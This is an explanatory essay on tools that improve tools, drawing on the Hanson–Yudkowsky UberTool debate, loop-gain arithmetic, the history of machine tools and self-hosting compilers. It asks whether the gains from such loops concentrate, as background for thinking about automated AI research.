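# Tools that build better tools: why their gains spread, and what this implies for automated AI research

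## What is a self-bootstrapping technology, and what would it mean for its gains to concentrate?

A self-bootstrapping technology is a tool or set of tools that people use to make better versions of itself. Machinists cut the parts of new lathes on old lathes, and engineers design computer chips on computers. If a better tool helps its owner make a still better one, an early lead might grow until nobody could catch up. In November 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, turned that possibility into an imaginary business plan in a blog exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

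Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool Corp that has picked out a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement. It may sell some minor patents along the way, but it would keep the main improvements in-house to make its own tool developers more productive. It would wait until its costs had fallen so far that it could enter and dominate most industries, then expand and more or less take over the world. Hanson asked readers to consider this plan as a venture capitalist would. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify an investment, so the investor needs to know what evidence would establish even that chance.

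The plan relies on two separate bets, that each improvement will help enough in producing further ones and that the improvements will stay inside the firm while this happens.

### Tools that aid one another

Hanson says that tool type A "aids" tool type B if people use A when they improve B. These relations can form a cycle, in which A aids B, B aids C, C aids D, and D aids A. Such cycles are common. Vinding observes in *When Machines Improve Machines* that people have always used the latest tools, along with older ones, to build the next ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly concede in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the term "recursive self-improvement" fits almost any technology since the dawn of humanity if it just means a technology contributing to its own improvement.

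So an investor learns very little from knowing that a tool belongs to a cycle. Hanson thought that the cycle's length and strength mattered. When a cycle is short and its tools help each other a lot, they may improve together especially fast, in what he called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms fade, and he reckoned that at most three in human history had an impact large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

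He did not list the three in that post, but elsewhere in the exchange he gives humans, farming and industry as the major past transitions. The numbers behind this come from a paper a decade older, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). It took a series for world output that the economic historian Brad De Long had worked out largely from population estimates, replaced the oldest entries, and fitted three periods of steady exponential growth to 54 data points spanning two million years. In rounded figures from Hanson's later IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, the doubling time fell from about a quarter of a million years under hunting to 900 years under farming and 15 under industry.

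The early data in this series are weak. In the discussion around *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a participant who had written a heavily mathematical paper on the same history conceded that the data are so poor that fancy mathematics isn't obviously better than verbal argument. The recent data are stronger and more informative about tools. From 1950 to 2003, a period that includes much of the computer revolution, world growth was fairly steady, and no single technology had much visible effect on it. Hanson counts writing, plastics and computers among the innovations that occur within an era of growth without changing its pace. His 1998 paper offers the explanation that a process growing faster than the economy around it almost always slows down as the size of that economy begins to limit it.

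World growth is only a rough test of the UberTool plan, though, because it doesn't show how the gains are distributed. A storm could make one firm enormously rich without changing the world's growth rate, or it could double that rate and enrich everyone about equally.

### Reproduction, self-improvement and mutual improvement

People who write about these loops often run together three abilities that have different consequences.

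A tool that can reproduce itself makes more copies, but the copies are no better than the original. Reproduction also comes in degrees. Yudkowsky pointed out, writing about molecular nanotechnology (the proposed manufacture of things atom by atom), that a device might make 25%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need an expensive computer chip from outside. If twenty-five countries were racing towards full self-replication, sharing some results and withholding others, no country would suddenly have it while the others had nothing.

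A tool can improve itself without getting better at making improvements. Yudkowsky's example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running the compiler on its own code might make it 50% faster, but this works only once, because the faster compiler uses the same techniques for speeding up code as the old one.

In a group of tools that improve one another, no single member has to do either of these things. A chip, for example, runs the software that engineers use to design new chips, and a factory full of other equipment then makes them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can likewise run through a research operation made up of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, although popular accounts of AI tend to picture a lone program rewriting itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also mentions groups of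 AI agents with complementary specialisms. This matters for UberTool because a loop with many members usually has many owners.

Yudkowsky disliked using one term for all of this. He thought that inventing agriculture, and so feeding more inventors, was a different event from a mind rewriting its own thinking algorithms. He wrote that one may argue the two would behave alike, but only after accepting that they are two different things. He has a point. A broad definition lets us compare the two, but it doesn't prove him wrong.

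Four technologies supply most of the historical evidence. Machine tools, such as lathes, planers and milling machines, are powered machines that shape metal, and machinists use them to make parts for more machine tools. A self-hosting compiler is written in the same programming language that it translates for the machine, so it can compile its own source code. It is the only one of the four that comes close to being a single tool working on itself. Electronic design automation (EDA) is software that engineers use to design, simulate and check chips, and it runs on chips of the previous generation. Interactive computing includes the mouse, hypertext and shared on-screen work, which Douglas Engelbart's team built in the 1960s as tools for building better tools.

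### Loop gain

Yudkowsky borrowed a measure of a loop's strength from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The effective neutron multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought a pile of graphite and uranium to a *k* of 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At a *k* of 0.9994, the reaction would have gradually died out.

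For tools, *k* is the loop gain: the further improvement that one unit of improvement brings about through the loop. Suppose a firm improves its tools by 10 points, on whatever scale it likes to use, and *k* is 0.2. The better tools lead to 2 more points, those to another 0.4, those to 0.08, and so on. Call the first gain *g* and the eventual total *T*. Everything after the first gain is *k* times the total, so *T* = *g* + *kT*, and therefore

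*T* = *g*(1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …) = *g* / (1 − *k*), for *k* below 1.

With these numbers *T* is 10 / 0.8, or 12.5, so the loop never adds more than a quarter of the original gain, however long the firm waits. The multiplier climbs steeply as *k* nears the threshold of 1. It is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9, and roughly 1,700 at Fermi's 0.9994. When *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, because each round adds at least as much as the one before.

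The formula holds *k* constant, but inventors tend to use up the easy improvements first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a similar ratio for AI research, dividing the gain that returns through the loop by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In that model, the ratio can rise above one, so that the loop amplifies for a while, and then fall below one again as opportunities run out. The formula also leaves out time. A firm gains little from a *k* of 1.1 if its tools take twenty years to go round the loop. In Burtsev's model, the length of the development cycle limits how fast the loop can amplify, and extra research effort can't raise that limit.

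Most loops also have several links, and their strengths multiply. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, and multiply the elasticities to get the strength of the loop. (Their threshold is also one, but it marks the point where the growth rate itself starts to rise, which is slightly different from the point where a series of gains never dies out.) The multiplication explains why Hanson cared about short cycles. If an improvement has to pass through three links and half of it survives each, *k* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. Weak links are also common. A tractor has thousands of parts, as Hanson notes in IEEE Spectrum, and even a spectacular improvement in one of them usually improves the tractor only a little.

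An industry that has improved very fast, such as computing, does not necessarily have a strong loop. Engineers, investors and competitors keep supplying new first gains from outside the loop, and enough of these can produce rapid progress even when *k* is only 0.2. Burtsev accordingly finds that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification.

The value of *k* also depends on where one draws the boundary. For a whole industry, *k* includes the help that every firm gives every other, while for one firm it includes only what comes back to that firm through its own work. Burtsev shows that every laboratory in a network can have a *k* below one while the network as a whole has a *k* above one. Suppose two laboratories each return 0.6 of any gain to themselves and pass 0.5 to the other. If either worked alone, its gains would shrink each round. Together they produce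 1.1 times as much improvement each round as in the round before, so their acceleration is self-sustaining even though there is no UberTool.

### Four senses of concentration

UberTool's plan ends with one firm leading most industries. Gains can also concentrate in other ways, and treating evidence for one kind of concentration as evidence for another causes much confusion.

Gains could concentrate in four ways. A firm may dominate the market for the tool, so that everyone who wants one has to buy it from that firm. A firm may instead keep the tool to itself and use it to beat its competitors at whatever they make, as UberTool plans to do. A country may have a national lead, meaning that its firms or armed forces have the technology well before those of other countries. Finally, a firm or a state may hold a decisive strategic advantage, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*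 (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines as superiority large enough for "overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world".

Dominating the sale of a tool conflicts with dominating its use, because a firm that sells to everyone gives its customers the productivity that UberTool wanted to keep. As Yudkowsky put it, a company can give its own people a 10% boost, or sell the product and give lots of people a 10% boost. A near-monopoly over a tool can therefore coexist with very wide use of it, although the monopolist may capture part of the users' gains through its prices. Hoarding a tool can also slow its improvement, because in Hanson's account most small improvements come from the people who build and use a thing every day, and a secret tool has few of them.

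The Industrial Revolution is the clearest case of gains that spread in one sense and concentrated in another. Britain started it, but according to Hanson's blog post *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a good deal relative to everyone else. The atomic bomb, by contrast, gave the United States a supreme military advantage for a short time after 1945, when nobody was selling the technology. Yudkowsky, who gives that example, found no similar moment in computing. People use computers to improve computers all the time, yet no group or country kept a sustained lead in computing power and compounded it into control of the world.

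Hanson argued that the advantage to early adopters has shrunk with each great transition, partly because people can now copy an idea without being displaced by those who had it first, and partly because it is harder for interdependent economies to displace one another. But a handful of transitions is weak evidence of a trend. A commenter under the post also objected that rivals can usually work out a farming method or an industrial machine by examining it, whereas the owner of an AI can keep the code on a private server.

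Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to naming their disagreement when Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. Leads grow when past wins make the next one easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when firms buy from one another, share standards and can see what the others are doing. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its next input. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the addition, and he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in human teams with tools.

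None of the four historical technologies put its makers in the position that UberTool wanted. There are two possible explanations, and both could be true. If their loops were too weak, a much stronger loop could break the pattern, and automated AI research might be one. If the gains spread to rivals and customers, a stronger loop could just as easily benefit everyone, and a would-be UberTool would first have to keep its gains from spreading.

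## How do machine tools make better machine tools, and who gained from them?

Machine tools are the oldest of the four technologies and the easiest to picture, because a lathe consists largely of shapes that lathes and planers can cut. But a machine that guides its cutter along a crooked rail will cut a crooked part, so each generation of machines could come out slightly worse than the one before. Engineers found several ways to prevent this, most of them between about 1775 and 1840.

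The simplest way was to rearrange a machine so that its faults mattered less. James Watt worked out the main improvement to his steam engine in 1765 but could not get a decent cylinder for it for ten years. Roe (1916), in *English and American Tool Builders*, quotes his complaint that an 18-inch cylinder was three-eighths of an inch wider in one direction than the other. Watt packed the gap around the piston with cork, oiled rags and old hats, and it still leaked. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a boring machine with a heavier bar to carry the cutter, ran the bar through the cylinder and supported its far end. This layout was stiffer than that of earlier machines and needed no better parts. By 1776 Wilkinson was boring 50-inch cylinders to within the thickness of an old shilling.

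### Correcting a screw

Screws were harder. A screw-cutting lathe works by copying a long master screw, called the lead screw, which turns beside the blank. The lead screw pushes along a carriage, the slide rest, which holds the cutter, and the cutter leaves a spiral groove in the blank as it turns between two supports. Gears connect the two rotations and set the spacing of the new thread. Henry Maudslay, a London engineer, built such a lathe in about 1800 with a lead screw of 30 threads to the inch and 28 interchangeable gears. It cut 30 threads to the inch with equal gears, and 60 with gears that turned the lead screw once for every two turns of the blank.

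Maudslay invented few of the elements of his screw-cutting lathe. French books had shown lead screws since 1569 and a slide rest by 1772. Roe credits him with combining these with changeable gears in a machine solid enough to do accurate work. But such a lathe also copies the errors of its lead screw onto the work. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* points out that the lathe can transfer only the accuracy its maker built into it.

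Maudslay therefore had to make his first lead screws with something other than a lathe. He held a crescent-shaped knife at a fixed angle against a turning cylinder of wood, tin or brass. The knife cut into the cylinder, and its slant moved the cylinder along while a small cutter formed the thread. He made hundreds of screws this way and used the best ones in his lathes.

Maudslay next averaged the errors in his guide screws. Charles Holtzapffel, a toolmaker who wrote the standard manual of the 1840s, describes how in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*. Maudslay turned the guide screw end for end, used different stretches of it, and sometimes coupled two guide screws with a jointed bar whose midpoint moved the tool. If one screw was a hundredth of an inch ahead at some point and the other was correct, the tool was only half that distance ahead. The bumps in two screws seldom fall in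 the same place, so the copy came out smoother than either original.

Averaging does little to correct an error that is always in the same direction. After much work, Maudslay had a seven-foot brass screw with an error of less than a sixteenth of an inch, or under one part in 1,300. Gears could hardly correct so small an error. Correcting one part in a thousand would have required a wheel with 1,000 teeth and another with 999, and Holtzapffel thought the true error was closer to one part in two thousand.

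Maudslay used a lever instead. Its short arm moved the tool, and its long arm, ten times the length, slid along a straight bar beside the lathe. When the bar was parallel to the tool's path, the lever had no effect. When he slanted the bar by one inch over its whole length, the lever drew the tool back by a tenth of an inch. To correct an error of a sixteenth of an inch, he had to slant the bar by five-eighths, which anyone can measure with a ruler. If he misplaced the bar by a hundredth of an inch, the tool moved by only a thousandth.

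Maudslay worked out how large a correction the lever should make by comparing the screw with a standard measure. In 1810 he and a friend named Barton, who used a different method, each made a 15-inch screw of the same pitch. The two screws agreed along their whole length when placed side by side, and both men thought them perfect. They gave the screws to Edward Troughton, a maker of astronomical instruments, who examined the threads through a pair of microscopes and found errors of every kind. Maudslay and Barton started again and eventually succeeded.

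So making better machine tools depended on better measurement as well as better cutting. An engineer cannot correct an error he cannot detect, however good his lathe. According to *Gauge Blocks*, a history of precision measurement, machine tools developed faster than measuring technology in the nineteenth century. Measurement was therefore probably the main limit on further improvement.

### Three plates

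A lathe or planer also needs flat surfaces for its carriage to slide on. A workshop checks them against a flat iron reference called a surface plate. The first plate is hard to make because there is nothing flat to compare it with.

A workman can't tell whether two plates are flat just by fitting them together, because a slightly domed plate A can fit a slightly hollow plate B perfectly. If he then makes a third plate, C, to fit A, C will also be hollow, and B and C will touch only around the edges.

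The reasoning takes three lines of algebra. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the three surfaces above a true plane at points that meet. Two plates fit when their heights cancel, so if every pair fits,

*a* + *b* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 0.

The first two equations make *b* and *c* both equal to −*a*. Putting that into the third gives −2*a* = 0, so all three heights are zero and the plates are flat.

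In the workshop this takes many rounds. Holtzapffel, in *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, tells the workman to pick the two plates that seem to share the same error, say A and B, and take equal amounts off both until they fit. The workman then fits the third plate, C, to A and tries it against B. If B and C don't fit, he corrects A and C together and tests them against B, then corrects B and C together and tests them against A, and so on until every pair fits.

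The three-plate method can miss one kind of error, a twist. According to CircuitousRoot, a website on old workshop methods, the usual explanation of the method is too simple because its algebra ignores that a workman turns a plate over to lay it on another, which makes a mirror image of its errors. Three plates with the same slight twist, like propeller blades, will therefore fit in every pairing. The workman can detect the twist by rotating one plate by a right angle or laying a straight-edge along both diagonals.

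*The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper of 1912, calls working plates in triplicate the only way to originate a true plane. Once a workshop has one good plate, it can make others by comparison. Holtzapffel advised setting the best plate aside for this, because copying was much less trouble than starting again. People often credit the triplicate method to Joseph Whitworth, who described it in 1840, but the engineer James Nasmyth remembered plates of this kind on the benches at Maudslay's works years earlier and thought the method was already old.

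Nearly all of this was handwork. The workman smeared a plate with red pigment and oil, rubbed another against it, and scraped away the metal wherever the colour came off on a high spot. If he took too much from one place, he had to lower all the rest to match. Holtzapffel recommended a paper screen to cut the glare so that the colour showed, and said the workman could feel high points with his fingers as a straight-edge rubbed over them. A planing machine saved the chipping and rough filing at the start, but the workman still had to scrape the plate at the end. According to CircuitousRoot, workers have finished the best machine slideways by hand scraping from the early nineteenth century to the present. Screws also continued to need correction. The Science Museum Group has a lathe that Armstrong Whitworth built in Manchester in 1904 specially for correcting lead screws.

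### Maudslay's works and the people who left it

Maudslay came closer than anyone else in this history to owning UberTool. He had the best screw-cutting lathes of his day, but *'Glorious Times'* (MacLeod and Nuvolari, 2009), a study of early British engineering, found no evidence that he ever made machine tools for sale. He used his tools to build other products, including flour mills, mint machinery and steam engines. This was profitable, and his works at Lambeth, in London, grew to several hundred men. Roe describes its lead in marine engines as unchallenged for many years.

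But Maudslay's employees took his methods with them when they left. *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age* (Cantrell and Cookson, 2002) gives the dates of their stays. Richard Roberts worked there from 1814 to 1816 and built a planing machine in 1817. Joseph Clement stayed from about 1815 to 1817 and was building his own planers in the 1820s. Whitworth, who was there around 1826, went on to standardise screw threads and became, in Roe's opinion, the foremost toolbuilder of the century. Nasmyth arrived in 1829 and later designed the steam hammer. A year or two was apparently long enough to learn what a good engineer needed. Cookson doubts that "spying" is the right word, since young mechanics routinely moved from shop to shop to finish their education, and knowledge in the trade advanced faster than it could be printed.

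Maudslay had done the same. He was Joseph Bramah's foreman at nineteen, helped him develop the slide rest, and left to set up on his own when Bramah refused to pay him more than 30 shillings a week.

MacLeod and Nuvolari drew a family tree of the leading engineering firms of 1750 to 1850, with an arrow from each employer to each employee who later became prominent. Most of the firms belong to one connected group. Maudslay has the most arrows. Judging by the scores, seven of the other 43 engineers had worked for him, compared with four each for Bramah, Watt and Matthew Murray. Employers generally did not treat these departures as hostile. They often subcontracted to one another, and a new shop run by a well-trained engineer could relieve a shortage as well as take away customers.

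Starting a workshop also cost little. MacLeod and Nuvolari quote the historian François Crouzet, who wrote that a skilled mechanic could begin in a single room with a few machine tools "which he built himself". Maudslay and Whitworth both started roughly this way. This matters a good deal for the UberTool plan, because a tool that can help make more tools of its kind can do so for a former employee as well as for its owner. The property that creates the loop therefore also makes it cheap to compete with the owner.

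The 1851 census counted 677 engineering firms, of which 457 had fewer than ten men and fourteen had more than 350 each. Those fourteen employed at least 4,900 men in total, more than all 457 small firms combined could have employed. So some engineers did become large employers, but fourteen firms shared that position.

Other industries gained more than one would expect from the small number of engineers. Mechanical engineering had 3.21% of British manufacturing jobs in 1851, yet machinery accounted for 28.57% of patents in the 1840s. MacLeod and Nuvolari warn that patents are a very imperfect measure of invention. Their machinery figure also includes steam engines, looms and printing presses but excludes machine tools, for which they found only 152 patents from 1617 to 1852. It therefore reflects what people did with accurate metalworking more than the tools themselves.

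Much of that invention came from the machines' users. They took out more patents than makers did on most spinning, weaving and papermaking machines, while makers took out more on steam engines and machine tools. Before about 1830, users mostly tried to use their inventions in secret. As patents became more secure, many switched to selling licences, and machine makers then refined the designs and supplied them to everyone else.

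### Technological convergence

In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), the economist Nathan Rosenberg gave the best-known explanation of why so many industries shared the same tools. Rifles, sewing machines and bicycles look very different, but their makers all have to turn, drill, mill and grind metal accurately. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. A toolmaker who had solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to another with minor changes. Convergence also made specialist toolmakers possible, since no single industry would have bought enough milling machines to keep a milling-machine firm in business.

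In Rosenberg's account, manufacturers at first built their own machines. As demand grew, some firms specialised in machinery, and later others split off to make only the tools for making machinery. His American examples show solutions spreading from one industry to another. Arms makers developed milling machines and turret lathes, which carry several cutters on a revolving head, and sewing-machine makers adopted them. In 1878 Albert Pope produced his first bicycles in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. Bicycles needed accurate ball bearings, which only grinding could produce, and the lathes that shaped their wheel hubs also worked well for locomotive crankpins. By 1905 many bicycle firms were making cars.

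Convergence seems to have been necessary for a tool to have wide effects. Between 1800 and 1808 Maudslay built a set of machines, designed by Marc Brunel, for making the wooden pulley blocks of naval ships. With them, ten unskilled men at Portsmouth dockyard could do the work of 110 skilled ones. Yet Roe found that the machines had little or no influence on other British manufacturing for two generations, and they did little to improve later tools. This was perhaps partly because few other industries had to shape large numbers of identical wooden parts.

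Historians have objected to parts of Rosenberg's account. A. E. Musson, a specialist in British engineering, argued that independent engineering firms were flourishing in Britain before the 1840s, when Rosenberg has them emerging in the United States, and that Rosenberg relied too much on Whitworth's praise of American methods. Musson still accepted the general account of how the industry developed and why it mattered, and disagreed mainly about which country was ahead. MacLeod and Nuvolari add that many British firms grew out of older trades such as iron founding, clockmaking and millwrighting (building mills and their gearing), rather than splitting off from users.

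*Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson 2010) provides better evidence on the stages. It examines 773 American patents for metalworking lathes, covering every year from 1836 to 1865 and then the first two years of each decade up to 1921. Among the patents that Thomson could trace to a firm, the share going to machine-tool makers rose from 26% in 1846–65 to 69% in 1910–21, which fits Rosenberg's account well. But over the whole period, firms that used lathes without selling them, including makers of screws, guns and harvesters, held 42% of the traceable patents.

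Some of the largest changes to machine tools came from companies outside the toolmaking industry. At Bethlehem Steel, Frederick Taylor developed a steel that let cutting tools run twice as fast, and General Electric led the way in fitting machine tools with their own electric motors. Bethlehem tried to enforce its patents on the steel against Niles-Bement-Pond, the largest American toolmaker, but it lost and the court annulled the patents.

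Thomson's figures also give a rough idea of how strong the loop was. Lathe patents rose from fewer than one a year in 1836–45 to more than 90 a year in 1920–21, but for much of that time employment in machinery grew even faster. There were about 30 lathe patents a year for every 100,000 machinery workers in 1870–71, and about 12 by 1920–21. If better lathes had been making it much easier to invent better lathes, we would expect patents per worker to have risen. The figures don't support the idea of a runaway loop, though the test is weak, because some patents are worth far more than others and inventors may have moved on to newer machines such as grinders.

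### Brown and Sharpe

Thomson also followed a single firm, the Brown and Sharpe Manufacturing Company of Providence, Rhode Island, which had nearly everything the UberTool plan requires. It began in clocks and precision instruments, and in the late 1850s it took a contract to make sewing machines. Its owner, Joseph Brown, found the available tools inadequate and designed better ones. He improved the turret lathe, invented a milling machine versatile enough for almost any toolroom, and devised a milling cutter that kept its shape when sharpened. In the 1870s he added a grinding machine. The firm used these tools to make its own products and sold them to anyone who wanted them.

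Brown and Sharpe's sales grew from 54 machines a year in the 1860s to 1,861 a year in the early 1900s. The buyers included competitors. In 1902 the company sold 118 machines to 41 other American toolmakers, about 8% of its domestic sales. Toolmakers rarely built every kind of tool they needed, so they bought from one another. Some firms copied machines instead of buying them. A Danish company copied a Brown and Sharpe milling machine and the wording of its advertisement.

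Despite its inventions, Brown and Sharpe made less than 3% of American machine tools in 1900. Thomson identified 106 of its prominent workers and found that almost 70% of them left for other firms, and that 38% of those who left founded new ones. The company had picked most of these names while preparing a history, so the list probably favours people who did well elsewhere, and ordinary machinists may have moved less. The patents are stronger evidence that the gains spread, because Brown and Sharpe used only about a fifth of the 872 that these workers received after joining the company.

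Charles Norton, who had developed the company's grinding machines, was one of those who left. He set up a firm to build much heavier ones, and his crankshaft grinder reportedly did in 15 minutes what had taken skilled men five hours. Car makers needed such machines. Henry Leland, who had persuaded Brown to design the original grinder, became president of Cadillac.

Brown and Sharpe regularly complained about other firms hiring its people, but it also benefited, because firms with its former employees bought about another 8% of its domestic output in 1902. James Hartness, who ran the Vermont toolmaker Jones and Lamson, handled departures better, endorsing his inventors when they left to start their own companies and investing in those companies.

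In 1929 the United States had 280 machine-tool firms with 47,000 workers. They had far more customers than that. In 1930 a trade survey put the number of machine tools in use in American metalworking at about 1,050,000. Niles-Bement-Pond combined three large toolmakers in 1899 and then bought a fourth, Pratt and Whitney, but it still faced hundreds of competitors. Thomson concludes that some firms rose but none came to dominate.

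### How long each country stayed ahead

Countries held their leads longer than firms did. Britain had developed most general-purpose machine tools by about 1840, and for much of the time it was developing them, it tried to keep its technology at home by law. During the eighteenth century Parliament banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating and prohibited the export of plans, models and certain machines, especially those for textiles. It lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

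The laws were largely ineffective, according to *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (Rosenbloom, 2025). The spinning jenny reached continental Europe four years after its introduction in Britain. Two other spinning machines took longer, with Richard Arkwright's water frame arriving after ten years and the spinning mule after twenty. Watt's engine arrived three years after it was patented. In 1787 British customs officials stopped an American, Tench Coxe, from smuggling out plans of the water frame, but he obtained models of it by another route within a year. British immigrants then brought over the knowledge needed to build Watt engines, and American shops made most of the Watt engines Americans used.

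These dates mark the first use of a machine abroad, which may be long before it became common. Rosenbloom thinks that getting the information was often easier than using it profitably under foreign conditions. For example, David Wilkinson of Rhode Island patented a slide rest in 1798, about when Maudslay was building his first lathes, so there was hardly a secret to protect. Even so, Thomson reports that American firms used almost no machine tools in 1820 and that machinists in Philadelphia did not know of the new lathe. A lack of skills and demand seems to have held the Americans back more than British law did.

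The Americans caught up first in special machines built for single operations. A British committee that had toured American arms factories reported in 1855 that the country's general engineering machinery was behind Britain's, but it admired these special machines, and Britain bought a set for its arsenal at Enfield. According to Musson, Britain stayed ahead in steam engines, locomotives and most machine tools until at least the 1860s. *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective* (Carlsson, 1983) says the United States took the overall lead before 1900. Britain's lead therefore lasted some sixty to ninety years from 1800, depending on which tools one counts, and in the last part of that period Britain was also buying American machines.

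Germany also had access to new machine-tool technology during the American lead. The historian Ralf Richter describes toolmakers in the United States and Germany as one interdependent community that exchanged technology and knowledge on an extraordinary scale, although historians have often contrasted American mass production with European craft methods. Carlsson gives an example of technology moving from Germany to the United States. In 1928 the German firm Krupp adapted cemented carbide, a very hard material, for cutting tools, and an American company had it within months. But American lathes were too weak to make good use of it, and engineers took until 1939 to develop machines with enough power and stiffness.

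The Second World War strengthened the American position. American factories bought so much equipment that the share of machine tools less than ten years old rose from 28% in 1940 to 62% in 1945, while much of the industry in Europe and Japan lay in ruins. The next major change, numerical control, also began in the United States. In 1948 John Parsons, an engineer and industrialist, was looking for a way to mill complicated aircraft wings from solid aluminium for the US Air Force. The work led to machines in which coded instructions guide the cutter. A factory could now change the product by changing the instructions, whereas earlier automatic machines had needed slow and costly resetting.

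Carlsson observes that numerical control reversed the direction of a century of development. American industry was strongest at making very large numbers of identical parts, whereas numerical control helped most with small batches and complex shapes. Japanese toolmakers focused on compact machines that ordinary workshops could afford, and many of them bought their electronic controls from the same supplier, Fanuc, which had begun as part of Fujitsu. Japan overtook the United States in machine-tool output in 1982, 34 years after Parsons began, and remained the largest producer until China passed it in 2009. American factories bought Japanese machines in large numbers, so they still had the use of these tools after the United States lost its lead in making them.

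## What does a compiler gain by compiling itself?

Improvements in machine tools spread slowly from workshop to workshop, and workmen still had to finish the best surfaces by hand. A compiler can compile itself on one computer in an hour or so, with no manual work. If the speed of this cycle were enough to cause runaway improvement, compilers should have been among the first tools to show it.

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C. A processor can only run machine code, a series of numbers that stand for very small steps. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code. An optimising compiler also tries to make the machine code faster or smaller, for instance by moving a calculation whose answer never changes out of a repeated block. A self-hosting compiler does all this to its own source code.

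Something else has to translate that code the first time. The idea of a self-compiling compiler is nearly as old as the compiler. According to *the first compiler was implemented in itself* (2017), Corrado Böhm described one in a thesis he submitted in Zurich in 1951. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin got one running at MIT in about 1962, for the language LISP. LISP already had an interpreter, a program that runs source code without translating it first, which is convenient but slow. Hart and Levin wrote their compiler in LISP, ran it on the interpreter and gave it its own source code. The compiler then produced a machine-code version of itself.

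Hart and Levin expected compiled functions to run about 40 times as fast as interpreted ones, according to a memo quoted in Olsen's *The First Lisp Compiler*. Olsen adds that the interpreter was not especially efficient. An earlier LISP compiler, by Robert Brayton, was written in assembly language, a notation close to machine code. Its supporters had argued that this would obviously make it faster than a compiler written in LISP. But it became hard to maintain after Brayton left, as McJones recounts in *Remembering Michael Levin (1940-2025)*. Because their compiler could compile itself, Hart and Levin could write it in LISP, which was more convenient, and still end up with machine code.

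### Three stages

GCC, a free compiler that dates from 1987, builds itself three times by default. Suppose an engineer has an old compiler and the source code for a new version of GCC.

1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The result, stage 1, follows the new version's rules for translating programs. But the old compiler produced its machine code, so it may run slowly.
2. Stage 1 translates the same source code again. The result, stage 2, follows the new rules and also benefits from them, so it runs at full speed.
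3. Stage 2 translates the same source code once more, which gives stage 3.

Stage 3 is a test and isn't expected to improve the compiler. It should be identical to stage 2, because the compilers that build them, stages 1 and 2, follow the same rules and so produce the same output from the same input. Stage 1 may just be slower. GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes comparing stages 2 and 3 as a check that the compiler is working properly, and GCC's installation guide warns of a potentially serious bug if they differ.

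A compiler's output depends on its source code, and its speed affects only how long that output takes to produce, so recompiling it with itself helps only once. The gain can be large. In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) measured the effect of optimisation on a set of programs that included GCC, which ran 2.8 times as fast with optimisation as without. The textbook chapter *Bootstrapping a Compiler* explains that a good compiler compiled by a crude one works correctly but runs slowly, and that compiling it again with itself makes it faster.

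GCC's engineers can make the compiler a little faster still by recording which paths it takes most often while compiling a program, then rebuilding it to favour those paths. In tests on GCC 3.3, this made it about 7% faster. Here too, repeating the process adds little or no further speed.

### When speed feeds back

Yudkowsky noticed a gap in this argument. If a compiler has a fixed amount of time to search for optimisations, running faster lets it search further, so its output does depend on its speed.

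He worked an example that deliberately favours the loop. The first round makes the compiler 20% faster, and he assumes that 20% more searching yields 20% more improvement. The extra speed then adds a fifth of 20%, or 4%, for a total of 24%. The extra 4% adds another 0.8%, for a total of 24.8%. With a loop gain of 0.2, the total can never pass 25%, so four-fifths of the benefit comes from the first round even though the loop is fully closed.

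Even 0.2 is probably too high. In an experiment in *Collective Mind, Part II* (2015), a tuning program tried 100 combinations of optimisation settings in an old version of GCC on a neural-network program, recompiling and running it each time. The best combination improved the running time by 27%. If every doubling of the effort contributed equally, 20% more searching would add about 1%, and Yudkowsky's total would be a little over 21%. This was one program and one kind of search, but optimisers generally find the easy improvements first, so further searching would tend to add even less.

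In his 2021 New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang uses compilers as part of his argument against runaway self-improvement. He imagines a slow compiler, CompilerOne, which translates the source code of a better one, CompilerTwo. CompilerTwo then translates its own source code and becomes fast. Repeating this last step only produces identical copies of CompilerTwo, so someone has to write CompilerThree.

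*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, an online reply, disputes what Chiang took from the example. A compiler does not invent new optimisations. It applies the ones its programmers gave it, and it has to leave the behaviour of every program unchanged, including its own. People who worry about an intelligence explosion have in mind a program that could write CompilerThree, and we can learn little about such a program from one that was never able to do so. Yudkowsky, who is one of those people, agrees with Chiang about compilers. The example does establish that a tool can become much faster without becoming any better at design.

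### People writing better compilers

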